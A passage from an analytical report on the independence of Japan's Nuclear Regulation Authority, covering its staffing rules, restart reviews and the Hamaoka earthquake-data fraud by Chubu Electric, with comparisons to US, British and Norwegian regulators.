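The Act bars anyone who runs or works for a nuclear business, or an organisation of such businesses, from serving as a commissioner, but it doesn't bar former employees. Shinya Nagasaki, for example, worked for Shikoku Electric Power from 1989 to 1991, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's (NRA) *Profile of Commissioners* (2025). He joined the NRA more than 30 years later, in 2024, so that job is unlikely to affect his independence much. All five current commissioners spent most of their careers in universities or research institutes.

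Academics can depend on the industry too, because operators fund research. The Act therefore requires the NRA to publish rules on disclosing past donations from operators and restricting new ones, but leaves the details to the NRA. Commissioners cannot hold office in a political party, and they need the prime minister's permission for paid outside work.

### The no-return rule

Japanese civil servants usually change posts every few years. An official on loan from METI to a regulator would expect to go back, and so would have good reason not to upset the people who controlled their next promotion. The no-return rule was meant to break this link by barring NRA staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power.

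The government at one point planned to apply the rule to only seven senior officials in an agency of 485, Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun article *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*. The law applied it to everyone, but allowed exceptions in the first five years for especially unavoidable reasons, taking into account the employee's motivation and aptitude. These exceptions are in the law's supplementary provisions, reproduced in the Cabinet Secretariat's collection of related articles and resolutions.

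Kurokawa's commission wanted the rule to apply from the start, without exceptions. But the NRA had to recruit most of its first staff from the old regulators, and some specialists might have refused to join if they could never leave for another nuclear post in government. The upper house's environment committee asked the government to apply the rule without damaging staff motivation. The lower house's committee wanted exceptions kept to a minimum.

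The exceptions expired in 2017, but the rule still covers only one way outside interests could influence staff. It does not stop METI officials from moving to the NRA, and it does not cover NRA staff who leave for jobs in industry.

### Expertise and money

Much of the government's own technical knowledge had been held outside the old agency, by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which had carried out inspections and safety analyses since October 2003. The 2012 law required the government to abolish JNES as soon as possible and move its staff into the NRA, according to an extract published by the Cabinet Secretariat. The House of Representatives' environment committee (2013) debated the bill to do this that November, and JNES merged into the NRA in March 2014.

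By March 2020 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had 1,008 employees, about 95% of its authorised number. In the previous year it had hired 33 people with experience in private companies and 22 new recruits. Hiring from industry brings in practical knowledge, but it also means the NRA still gets some of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

The NRA still has difficulty keeping specialists. A team organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the regulator in January and February 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reported that the team praised its transparent decisions but recommended a multi-year plan to preserve the expertise that independent decisions require. The team also said the government could help by giving the NRA more freedom to hire and move staff. The no-return rule limits that freedom, so protecting the NRA from METI can make it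 a somewhat less attractive place to work.

The Act required the government to secure enough money for the NRA's recruitment, training and facilities, and to keep separate accounts for it, but did not give the NRA an income of its own. The NRA charges fees for applications and inspections, but it still relies on the government to propose its budget and the Diet to approve it. Its financial independence is therefore weaker than the legal protection for its commissioners.

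### Decisions in public

The Act requires the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to disclose its information thoroughly to guarantee "the public's right to know". The NRA must also report to the Diet every year. It held 67 commission meetings in the year to March 2026, and it normally broadcasts these meetings and its technical reviews online.

Private conversations between regulators and companies are harder to monitor. In 2012, the upper house's committee asked the NRA to write rules for contact with operators. The NRA later began publishing automatic transcripts of staff interviews with the companies, and posted 486 of them in the year to March 2020. Publishing them was a direct response to the collusion that Kurokawa's commission described. Operators can still argue for weaker requirements, but outsiders can see more of the argument. Transcripts cannot capture informal conversations,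 and few people outside the industry have the time or knowledge to read hundreds of technical discussions.

### Recommendations that Japan did not fully adopt

Kurokawa's commission wanted parliament to supervise the regulator and the operators much more closely than it has done.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A permanent Diet committee to monitor nuclear regulators | The House of Representatives has a special committee |
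| Audits of power companies led by the Diet, with a right to enter their premises | Not adopted |
| An independent body to shortlist commissioners, with the Diet making the final choice | The prime minister chooses, and the Diet can approve or reject |
| A no-return rule without exceptions from the start | Exceptions allowed for five years |
| New standards for old reactors, with a clear line between those that must close and those that can use a second-best solution | Standards apply to old reactors, but the NRA judges compliance case by case |
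| A new independent commission to investigate unresolved questions | Not adopted |

The shortlist would have made it harder for a prime minister to nominate only sympathetic candidates. Under the current system, a ruling party that controls both houses can usually get its choices approved.

The government also kept the NRA under the environment ministry. In a 2015 review, it considered moving the NRA to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, but found no clear need. The NRA probably lost little independence as a result, because that depends more on the commissioners' terms and powers than on which ministry houses them.

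Thirteen years after the accident, Kurokawa told a special committee of the Diet that little in Japan had changed, according to the industry association JAIF. Satoshi Ishibashi, who had supported his investigation, complained that the Diet had failed to act on the recommendations. Both were judging the response to their own proposals, and Kurokawa's remark was too broad to assess the NRA fairly. But at the same hearing, a lawmaker from the governing party called monitoring the regulator an important duty, then asked about the harm done by excessive regulation. Closer supervision by parliament could therefore have weakened the NRA as easily as strengthened it.

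### How a restart review works

New safety standards took effect in July 2013. Operators had to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis. Measures against severe accidents, which had been largely voluntary, became compulsory. Plants needed more backup power and ways to cool a damaged reactor if the normal equipment failed. The Cabinet Office called the regulations the strictest in the world, which is hard to verify because countries face different hazards and write their rules differently.

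A reactor licensed under the old rules goes through six main stages before it returns to normal operation:

1. **Application.** The operator asks to change the reactor's basic permit. It submits its estimates of the strongest earthquake shaking and highest tsunami the plant must withstand, together with its proposed design changes.
2. **Questioning.** NRA staff, usually with a commissioner present, question the operator at public meetings. The company often has to do more surveys or calculations and revise its application.
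3. **Permission.** The NRA publishes a draft assessment for comment, and the commissioners then decide whether the basic design meets the standards.
4. **Detailed approval.** The NRA examines the detailed design and construction plan, and the operator's rules for running the plant safely.
5. **Local consent.** The operator seeks the agreement of the prefecture's governor and the host municipality, often while the detailed work continues.
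6. **Inspection and restart.** Inspectors check the completed work and observe the reactor as it starts up.

The review can take more than a decade. Hokkaido Electric applied to restart unit 3 at its Tomari plant in July 2013, and the NRA granted the basic permit on July 30, 2025. Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether a fault beneath the site was active. After the decision, the NRA sent staff to explain it at seven public meetings and to the Hokkaido assembly.

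In practice, a governor can block a restart that the NRA has approved, even though local consent is not part of the NRA's legal test. The need for consent rests on custom and on safety agreements between operators and local governments. It gives residents some protection if the regulator is too lenient, but a governor may agree to a restart for the sake of jobs and subsidies, or refuse for reasons unrelated to the reactor's safety.

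The NRA's permit doesn't depend on a workable evacuation plan. The NRA writes national guidelines, while local governments prepare the plans with help from the Cabinet Office. By March 2026, 130 of the 135 municipalities that needed a plan had one.

### Who supplies the earthquake data

The operator produces most of the evidence for its own review. It surveys nearby faults, decides which earthquakes they could cause and calculates how strongly each would shake the plant. Buildings, pipes and pumps must withstand the strongest plausible shaking, so a higher estimate can require expensive reinforcement.

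One method models the shaking of a large earthquake by combining many simulated small ones. The simulation is partly random, so repeated runs give different results, and the operator may select one run to represent the rest. A reviewer who sees only that run cannot tell whether the operator discarded others because they were inconvenient.

The 2012 law made the people who judge the safety evidence more independent, but power companies still produce that evidence. The NRA's commissioners include a seismologist, and its staff can challenge a company's assumptions or ask for another calculation. These checks work best against honest mistakes. At Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant, however, an independent committee found that workers had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, as World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

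### Applying new standards to old reactors

Under the old system, an operator could generally keep running a reactor that met the rules in force when the government licensed it. A 2012 amendment to the reactor law introduced back-fitting, which means applying new safety standards to plants licensed under older ones. The NRA can now order an operator to modify or stop using a plant that falls short of current standards.

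Kurokawa's commission supported back-fitting but was concerned that a regulator might hesitate to raise its standards at all if every new one forced expensive work at existing plants. The commission therefore wanted a clear distinction between reactors that had to close and those that could adopt a second-best solution. The NRA instead often gives operators a grace period, which makes a new requirement easier to introduce but leaves plants without the added protection in the meantime.

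For example, the 2013 standards require a backup control facility that could cool a reactor after a terrorist attack. Operators had five years to complete it, counted from the NRA's approval of the main plant's detailed design. In June 2026 the NRA's secretariat proposed starting this period only when the NRA confirms that the main plant is ready for use. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* that the NRA extended the deadlines that summer, preventing a shutdown. The later start has some logic, since a reactor is less dangerous while it is shut, but it also lets a reactor run for the whole grace period without the facility.

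The 2012 amendment also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. The fixed limit helped the regulator because an old reactor had to close unless its owner won an extension, and the NRA didn't have to prove that the plant was dangerous. Forty years was not a technical threshold for safety, since parts age at different rates and operators can replace many of them.

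A 2023 law moved decisions about reactors' operating life to METI, while the NRA still checks the effects of ageing. Since June 2025, operators of older reactors have needed the NRA's approval for long-term management plans.

### The advantage of regulating closed plants

Like the 40-year limit, the restart reviews required the operator to persuade the NRA, and a reactor stayed shut without its approval. Japanese reactors must stop regularly for inspection, and after the accident the government and local leaders were unwilling to let them start again. By May 2012 every reactor was offline. Two at the Ohi plant restarted that summer, before the NRA existed, and shut down again in September 2013. No reactor ran again until August 2015.

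Delay was expensive for the operators, which had to maintain idle plants and buy fuel to replace their output, so they had a strong reason to answer the NRA's questions and pay for improvements. If the reactors had been running, the NRA would have had to order shutdowns and justify the loss of electricity to the government and the courts. The FAA had comparable leverage over Boeing while the 737 MAX was grounded, but much less while airlines were flying it.

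This leverage also had drawbacks. Households and businesses paid for some of the imported fuel, which gave politicians a reason to press for faster reviews. An operator facing years without income could also be tempted to submit a convenient earthquake estimate. Slow reviews were not necessarily careful, either. The IAEA's team recommended in 2026 that the NRA match its effort more closely to the level of risk, particularly in licensing, and the NRA had already identified review efficiency as a problem.

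The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) loses some of its advantage over operators with every restart. Once a reactor is running, regulatory delay costs the operator little, and the NRA has to order a shutdown to stop it.

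## Has Japan's nuclear regulator used its independence?

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has used its independence against power companies several times, at considerable cost to them, but it has resisted the government less. It also for years accepted manipulated earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant, because its staff questioned the operator's assumptions but did not check how the operator had produced its results.

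### Restarts, refusals and shutdowns

By September 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the Fukushima accident had restarted, according to World Nuclear News. The first restarted in August 2015, so fewer than three have restarted every two years on average. Reactors stop regularly for inspection, so not all 15 run at once. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) gives the NRA's figure of 11 in operation that month.

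The slow pace of restarts is weak evidence that the NRA is strict, since governors and courts delayed some of them and operators retired many old reactors rather than pay to upgrade them. The NRA's own decisions are better evidence. By the end of 2025, it had granted the basic permit to 18 reactors and refused it to one, unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant.

Japan bars companies from building reactors directly above active faults. Tsuruga's owner, Japan Atomic Power, had to show that a fault near the reactor was inactive, or at least did not extend beneath it. In February 2020 the NRA disclosed that the company had rewritten its records of a drilling survey, mostly at points crucial to this question. Japan Atomic Power said it had only meant to reflect a change in its observation method. Toyoshi Fuketa, then the NRA's chairman, called this explanation "preposterous", and the NRA halted the review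 in August 2021, as Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* reports. The NRA later resumed the review, stopped it again over further errors, and refused the permit on November 13, 2024, because the company had not ruled out an active fault beneath the reactor.

This was the first refusal under the 2013 standards and the clearest case of the NRA passing the refusal test. The decision left Japan Atomic Power with an idle reactor when the government wanted more nuclear power. The company can apply again if it finds better evidence, and has said it will.

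The NRA has been less consistent about the backup control facilities that plants need in case of a terrorist attack. It first gave every plant until July 2018 to build them, then in 2015 replaced that deadline with the five-year grace period. When three companies said in April 2019 that they would miss the later deadlines, the NRA refused to give them more time. Kyushu Electric had to shut Sendai 1 in March 2020 and Sendai 2 that May, and neither restarted until late that year. The shutdowns showed that the NRA would stop reactors that were already running, but in 2026 it extended the deadlines, which spared operators further shutdowns of this kind.

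The NRA's longest sanction was against TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi. In September 2020 an employee at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. The NRA later learned that many of the plant's intruder sensors had been out of order, without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible, and it lifted the ban in December 2023. The ban probably delayed the restart by less time than it lasted, because the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until November 2025. Unit 6 started up in January 2026.

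The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa case also exposed a problem inside the NRA. Its secretariat, the staff who prepare the commissioners' decisions, heard about the misused card almost immediately, but the commissioners did not learn of it until January 2021. In the meantime, they accepted that TEPCO was fit to run the plant.

### The industry ministry's influence

Critics of the NRA have focused on its links with the government, especially with METI, the industry ministry. They first objected to the choice of commissioners. In September 2012 the prime minister used his temporary power to appoint all five without the Diet's consent, which came only in February 2013. Opponents distrusted the first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, because he had spent his career in government nuclear research.

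A more serious dispute followed in 2014, when the government replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom many in the industry considered too strict, at the end of his first term. One of the two new commissioners was Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had sat on the board of the industry association JAIF until 2012. The previous government had written guidelines against appointing people with recent industry ties, but its successor did not apply them. The law allowed the appointment, and Tanaka's expertise was relevant. Still, fixed terms could not prevent a government that wanted restarts from waiting for the term of a commissioner whom operators found difficult to end and then replacing him.

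In July 2022, former METI officials held all three of the secretariat's most senior posts for the first time. This was partly because the old regulator belonged to METI and most experienced nuclear inspectors had worked there. The no-return rule should reduce these officials' incentive to please the ministry, but a career at METI can still shape their contacts and assumptions.

Those contacts mattered when the government decided to let reactors run for longer. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, published internal documents showing that the secretariat had discussed the change with METI before the commissioners took it up. The secretariat acknowledged seven meetings, starting in July, and said it had kept no minutes. It denied coordinating the policy improperly. Officials have to consult each other when a change affects two laws, but the NRA had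 promised to work in public, and nobody outside could check the denial. The NRA later required its staff to record such meetings.

The commissioners approved the change on February 13, 2023 by four votes to one, and the Diet passed the law that May. The law moved the 40-year limit out of the statute that the NRA administers and let METI decide on extensions. Reactors can still operate for a total of 60 years, but METI can now exclude time that a reactor spent shut for safety reviews or court orders. A reactor that stood idle for 12 years during a review could therefore run until it was 72 years old.

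Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, cast the vote against. He argued that the change had no basis in new scientific findings and did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that a longer, stricter review would now result in an older reactor running afterwards. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that a deadline set outside the NRA had rushed the discussion.

The majority relied on the NRA's 2020 position that how long Japan uses its reactors is a question of energy policy. That position has some logic, and the NRA can still shut a reactor that fails its checks on ageing. But the NRA gave up a limit that had put the burden of proof on operators, and did so on the government's timetable. The episode is the best evidence that the NRA is less independent of ministers than of power companies.

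### What courts and foreign reviewers found

Residents who distrust the NRA's approvals have often gone to court. Most have lost, but judges have sided with residents in several important cases.

| Court and date | Reactors | Main finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsu District Court, March 2016 | Takahama 3 and 4 | The operator had not shown that the plant was safe, and meeting the NRA's standards did not settle the matter | Osaka High Court lifted the injunction in March 2017 |
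| Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | Ikata 3 | The NRA was wrong to accept the site, given the risk of a huge eruption of Mount Aso | The same court lifted the injunction in September 2018 |
| Hiroshima High Court, January 2020 | Ikata 3 | The operator had not surveyed a nearby fault properly and had underestimated volcanic ash | The same court lifted the injunction in March 2021 |
| Osaka District Court, December 2020 | Ohi 3 and 4 | The NRA had left a necessary step out of its earthquake review | The government appealed, which kept the permit in force |

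The injunctions are difficult to interpret. The judges who issued them were not experts in seismology, and other judges reversed all three after hearing much the same evidence. But courts often reverse such injunctions only because they defer to the NRA's expertise, so the reversals are little evidence of whether the NRA used that expertise well.

The Osaka judgment is more useful because the residents had sued over the NRA's permit itself. Operators estimate an earthquake's size from the size of the fault, using a formula that gives an average, so some earthquakes are stronger than it predicts. Under the NRA's own guide, reviewers were supposed to account for this variation. The court found that the NRA had accepted the average for Ohi without considering whether to add anything to it.

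Foreign regulators have judged the NRA more favourably. An IAEA team praised its independence and transparency in 2016 but told Japan to strengthen its inspections, and a new inspection system took effect in April 2020. The IAEA gave another favourable review in early 2026, weeks after the Hamaoka scandal became public. Such teams mainly compare a country's laws, procedures and staffing with international standards and do not recalculate a reactor's earthquake risk. In 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA also judged the NRA's predecessor to be effectively independent.

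### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, above the expected source of a very large earthquake in the Nankai Trough. It is Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant. The company shut it in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015.

Chubu used the partly random method of simulating large earthquakes from small ones. Random numbers stood in for details that nobody can predict, such as exactly how the fault would break, so each run produced a different pattern of shaking, known as a wave. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it chose one wave to represent each earthquake as follows:

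1. It ran the simulation 20 times with different random numbers.
2. It calculated how strongly each wave would shake structures that sway at different speeds, and averaged the 20 results.
3. It compared each wave with the average in three directions (north–south, east–west and vertical) and chose the one with the smallest total difference.

This procedure, which Chubu did not follow, would have produced a typical wave. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, considers even this procedure too rough for a nuclear plant.

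Chubu described two other methods in its interim report of March 31, 2026. In the first, which it had used since about 2012, staff had a contractor produce many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets. They then picked one set and presented its most typical wave. The set that the NRA saw matched every step of the official procedure, but the NRA did not know about the others.

Under the second method, which began in 2018, staff abandoned the procedure entirely. In some cases they put all 2,000 waves from 100 sets into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within a design limit the company had already set by a different technique. They chose a suitable wave from these, then looked for 19 others whose average would make it appear typical. For some combined earthquakes, they accepted waves up to 10% above the limit and consulted the engineers responsible for the plant's equipment and buildings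 before choosing. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the selection sometimes involved nearly 30,000 data points.

A simplified calculation shows why the second method was so much more powerful. Suppose each wave's strength is a single number, normally distributed around the true average. The average of 20 waves varies less than a single wave does, by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). The weakest of 100 such averages can therefore be expected to fall only about half a standard deviation below the true average, compared with about 3.4 standard deviations for the weakest of 2,000 individual waves. Chubu did not necessarily want the weakest wave, since it only had to stay near its limit, but the second method gave it a much wider range to choose from.

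The company had a clear financial motive, since a lower estimate could make the strengthening work cheaper and quicker. A Chubu presentation of January 2024 gives a maximum of 1,200 gal for the area around units 1 to 4, a little more than the acceleration of gravity (one gal is one centimetre per second squared). That figure came from the limit set by the other technique, while the simulated earthquakes reached 1,173 gal.

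Nobody has established how high the estimate should have been, and Chubu wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet been able to determine this. The falsification could have led to a restart with too little protection against earthquakes, but it did not endanger a running reactor because the plant was shut throughout.

### Why years of review missed it

The NRA challenged Chubu's assumptions about the earthquakes themselves. From 2016 it pressed the company over a fault close to the plant, now called A-17, which Chubu did not at first consider active. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on this fault in its calculations. It also told the company to assume that earthquakes near the plant could begin less than 8 kilometres down, and Chubu settled on 5 kilometres. Both changes were likely to increase the estimated shaking.

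Chubu introduced its second method in response to these demands, when the first no longer produced a wave it wanted. The NRA had got Chubu to adopt more realistic assumptions about the earthquake, but the company controlled the calculation that followed. The tougher review therefore also led Chubu to falsify the result more thoroughly.

The papers that Chubu submitted gave reviewers little reason for suspicion, since they showed 20 waves with the chosen one near the middle, as the company had described. Reviewers would have needed to know how many other sets existed to detect the first method, and to trace each wave back to the simulation that produced it to detect the second. At Tsuruga, by contrast, NRA staff could compare the rewritten drilling records with an earlier version that the plant's operator had already submitted.

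Even a commissioner who was prepared to oppose the government in public approved Chubu's false data, because he had no reliable way of seeing that they were false. Akira Ishiwatari, who had cast the only vote against the government's operating-life policy, was in charge of the review meeting on September 29, 2023, where Chubu's estimate was settled. 原子力規制委員会's *原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 第1191回 議事録* (2023), the NRA's minutes, lists seven members of the agency's secretariat beside him. Chubu's delegation included ten people from the department that had produced the estimate.

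Chubu's internal checks were poor. The department gave its contractor instructions in meetings and by email instead of in a written specification, and a small group reviewed the choice of waves without recording the reasons for it. In 2018, after the NRA complained that evidence was missing from the company's submissions, Chubu appointed in-house experts from outside the earthquake team to check them. But no rule required managers to confirm that the team had acted on the experts' comments.

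From August 2018, people in the department repeatedly pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not describe what the team was really doing. Senior management dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and again in 2021, according to World Nuclear News. The law protected the NRA's commissioners from being fired, but the engineers who knew about the falsification worked for Chubu, and nothing obliged their managers to pass on such concerns.

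The NRA also had a warning from Tsuruga. By February 2020 it knew that the plant's operator had altered geological records. Chubu then submitted final versions of 92 of the 225 Hamaoka earthquake estimates at three meetings between July 2020 and April 2022. The NRA treated Tsuruga as a problem with one company and did not start asking other operators for the original records behind their results.

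### From the tip-off to the resignations

In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA about the falsified data. The NRA contacted Chubu on May 15 and held four meetings with the company that year. After the first meeting, Chubu's staff assured their president that they could answer the technical questions, but did not mention any misconduct.

The NRA's request for documents led to the disclosure of the two methods, which almost a decade of technical discussion had not revealed. At the fourth meeting, on October 30, the NRA asked to see the contractor's original reports and the documents showing Chubu's instructions to the contractor. Within four weeks, the department admitted to the company's compliance staff that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation. Chubu reported the two methods to the NRA on December 18 and announced them publicly on January 5, 2026.

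The NRA suspended the review after Chubu's admission and announced on January 7 that it was scrapping the process. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the fabrication "outrageous" and said that even data the NRA had already approved would need a fresh review, according to Newsday. A week later the NRA formally ordered Chubu to report what had happened and why, and on January 26 it began an inspection.

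The inspection uncovered further misconduct. In July the NRA's secretariat reported that Chubu had collected and rewritten data after the inquiry began, affecting 69 of the 225 estimates. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRA told its staff to find out whether executives had taken part.

A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported on September 11 that it had found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 estimates, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Xinhua later reported that the committee had too few documents to judge the other 17. In March, Chubu could confirm either method from its contractor's reports in only 108 cases.

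The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation. But it found that top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the long review, ABC News reports. The staff had also developed their own theory to justify the practice, according to the Nagoya broadcaster CBC. These findings suggest that falsification had become routine for some employees, so one honest manager would have been less likely to stop it.

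Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that Hayashi and Katsuno announced their resignations on September 14 and that Chubu filed to withdraw both applications on September 25. The withdrawal spared the company a formal refusal like the one at Tsuruga. Hayashi said Chubu would apply again after reforming itself.

On October 30, METI concluded that Chubu needed a business improvement order under the electricity business law and gave the company until November 12 to respond, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産省、中部電力に業務改善命令へ 浜岡原発の地震動評価の不正で弁明の機会 期限は11月12日* (2026). *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), a Jiji Press report, states that Chubu sent the minister an improvement plan on November 26 and announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to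 return half of six months' pay, and said a former head of the department would return half of two years' salary. Hayashi received no punishment.

At the beginning of December, the NRA had not yet imposed its own sanction. Its secretariat had already rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, according to Japanese media reports cited by Xinhua, and observers expected a decision before the end of the year.

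### What the NRA plans to change

When the scandal broke, companies did not face criminal penalties for false statements in safety review applications. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reports that the NRA decided in May 2026 to consider changing this and hopes the government will submit a bill to the Diet in 2027. The prospect of prosecution could make engineers less willing to follow improper instructions and give them a stronger argument when they refuse. But penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught, and the NRA caught Chubu because of a whistleblower.

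The NRA is also considering requiring operators to keep important data traceable, so that reviewers can follow a result back to its source. However, Yamanaka told a Diet committee on November 24 that the NRA would not run its own calculations to cross-check the companies' results, according to *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Kotaro Tatsumi, the Communist lawmaker who questioned him, said the outside lawyers had concluded that such checks would have deterred some of the fraud. He also said that, according to their report, Chubu's staff had feared cross-checking most.

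Repeating every calculation would take scarce specialists when reviews are already slow, and the companies might feel less responsible for their own results. But check calculations would not be new to the NRA. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, whose staff joined the NRA in 2014, used to run them for the old regulator. In 2016 the NRA itself recalculated the estimated earthquake shaking at the Ohi plant after Shimazaki, by then a former commissioner, questioned the formula behind the estimate. The commissioners did not trust the result and kept the original figure, which suggests that the NRA needed more practice at such calculations.

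Checking a small sample would have been enough at Hamaoka. The contractor's reports contained evidence of one of the two methods in at least 108 of the 225 cases. If the NRA had picked five cases at random and read the original reports, it would have had about a 96% chance of finding this evidence in at least one. Chubu might have told its contractor to record less if it had expected such checks, so the NRA would sometimes need to run a simulation too. The NRA could also choose the random numbers itself, so that a company would have no sets to discard.

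Traceable data would make these checks easier, but someone would still have to carry them out. The 69 rewritten estimates show that a company can also alter its records once it knows an investigation has started, so the NRA would be safer collecting the original data when the company first produces them. Kamisawa makes the more basic criticism that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data, and how Chubu had arrived at them, after demanding a new calculation from the company.

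The NRA's own record-keeping also came into question. *Shimbun Akahata* reported that on December 3, 2026, the NRA's secretariat apologised for using AI to alter documents about the Hamaoka case that it supplied to a member of the Diet. This was far less serious than Chubu's fraud, but the NRA depends on public documents to show that it no longer colludes with the industry.

### Are the reviews too slow?

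Power companies and their supporters in the governing party have complained for years about slow reviews. The NRA's standard period for deciding on a basic permit is two years, but at Hamaoka, settling the ground motion estimate alone took more than eight years from the first meeting on it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government wants faster restarts. The IAEA's 2026 recommendation that the NRA match its effort more closely to risk also gives the complaint some support from outside the industry.

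The NRA replies that companies cause much of the delay by submitting incomplete or unconvincing evidence. Chubu has acknowledged that it repeatedly left necessary evidence out of its submissions before May 2018. At Tsuruga, the NRA stopped the review twice because it could not trust the documents. In both cases, the NRA could have decided faster only by accepting worse evidence.

Delay may still have contributed to the fraud at Hamaoka, because the outside lawyers linked the fraud to management's anger over the schedule. But delay cannot explain how the fraud began, because Chubu was already choosing favourable sets of waves by about 2012, before the new standards took effect and roughly two years before it submitted its first application.

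## What made these reforms effective or cosmetic?

The reforms worked best where a company could not proceed until it had satisfied the regulator and the regulator had engineers who could check the company's evidence for themselves. New laws and separate agencies helped preserve these conditions but rarely created them. Older reforms in Britain, Norway and the United States support parts of this explanation and complicate others.

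### The three regulators against the five tests

No regulator passes every test, and the offshore one does worst.

| Test | FAA | US offshore safety regulator | Japan's NRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Mostly passes. It has no duty to promote flying, and Congress repealed its targets for faster certification | Passed in part from 2011, with safety and leasing under one assistant secretary. Fails since July 2026 | Passes. The ministry that promotes nuclear power cannot direct it |
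| Personnel | Passes in part. It can reject unit members, but Boeing decides their pay and promotion | Passes in part. Its inspectors are civil servants, but the head of safety has never had a fixed term | Mostly passes. Commissioners have fixed terms, but former METI officials have held the top staff posts |
| Evidence | Passes in part. Boeing must disclose more, but FAA audits missed a recurring factory problem | Passes in part. It inspects often, but companies choose who verifies critical equipment | Fails. It accepted manipulated earthquake data for years |
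| Refusal | Passes since 2024. It held 737 MAX production at 38 a month for 21 months | Little evidence. The costliest refusal came before the split, at the president's request | Passes against companies, less clearly against the government |
| Durability | Passes in part. The 2020 Act stands, but Congress relaxed one deadline and let the extra funding authorization lapse | Fails. One secretary's order undid another's | Mostly passes. The 2012 law stands, but the NRA lost control of the 40-year limit |

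These results are judgements, and those in the evidence row depend partly on luck. The NRA fails that test because a whistleblower came forward, and a regulator that hasn't been caught accepting bad data may just not have had one.

Strong legal protection and good conduct do not always go together. The NRA has the strongest legal protection of the three, but also the worst known failure involving evidence. The FAA still relies on checkers whose careers Boeing controls, yet it limited Boeing's output for almost two years.

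### Three older reforms

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil and gas, also inspected platforms for safety. It had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use", as Vielvoye (1990) reported. The government accepted all his recommendations and moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

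Britain separated the mandates for production and safety without blaming the disaster on a conflict between them. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, the energy secretary John Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, but he also said that Cullen had not based his decision on independence.

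Norway's best-known separation changed even less. In 2004 it moved safety supervision from its Petroleum Directorate, which also managed the country's oil, to a new Petroleum Safety Authority, now called Havtil. Havtil's *Our history* explains that the new reporting line "entailed no change", because the directorate's safety division already answered to the labour ministry. A bigger reform had come in 1985, after the accommodation platform Alexander L. Kielland capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. The government put the directorate in charge of coordinating the many agencies that had each supervised part of offshore safety.

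The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed and regulated nuclear power. By 1974, the industry's supporters and critics agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over regulation when it opened in January 1975. Just over four years later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny examined the NRC.

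### Laws and orders

Of the two American splits, the one made by statute has lasted longer. The separate offshore bureaus, created by order, lasted less than 15 years before an Interior secretary merged them. The NRC has existed for more than 50, and *Atomic Fission*, an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), describes how the agency survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

The NRC has survived, but its independence has weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for construction and operating licences, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first commissioner any president had fired, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member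 of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that a board steering the changes includes officials from the Energy Department, which inherited the old commission's promotional work. Trump made these changes without asking Congress to repeal the 1974 law.

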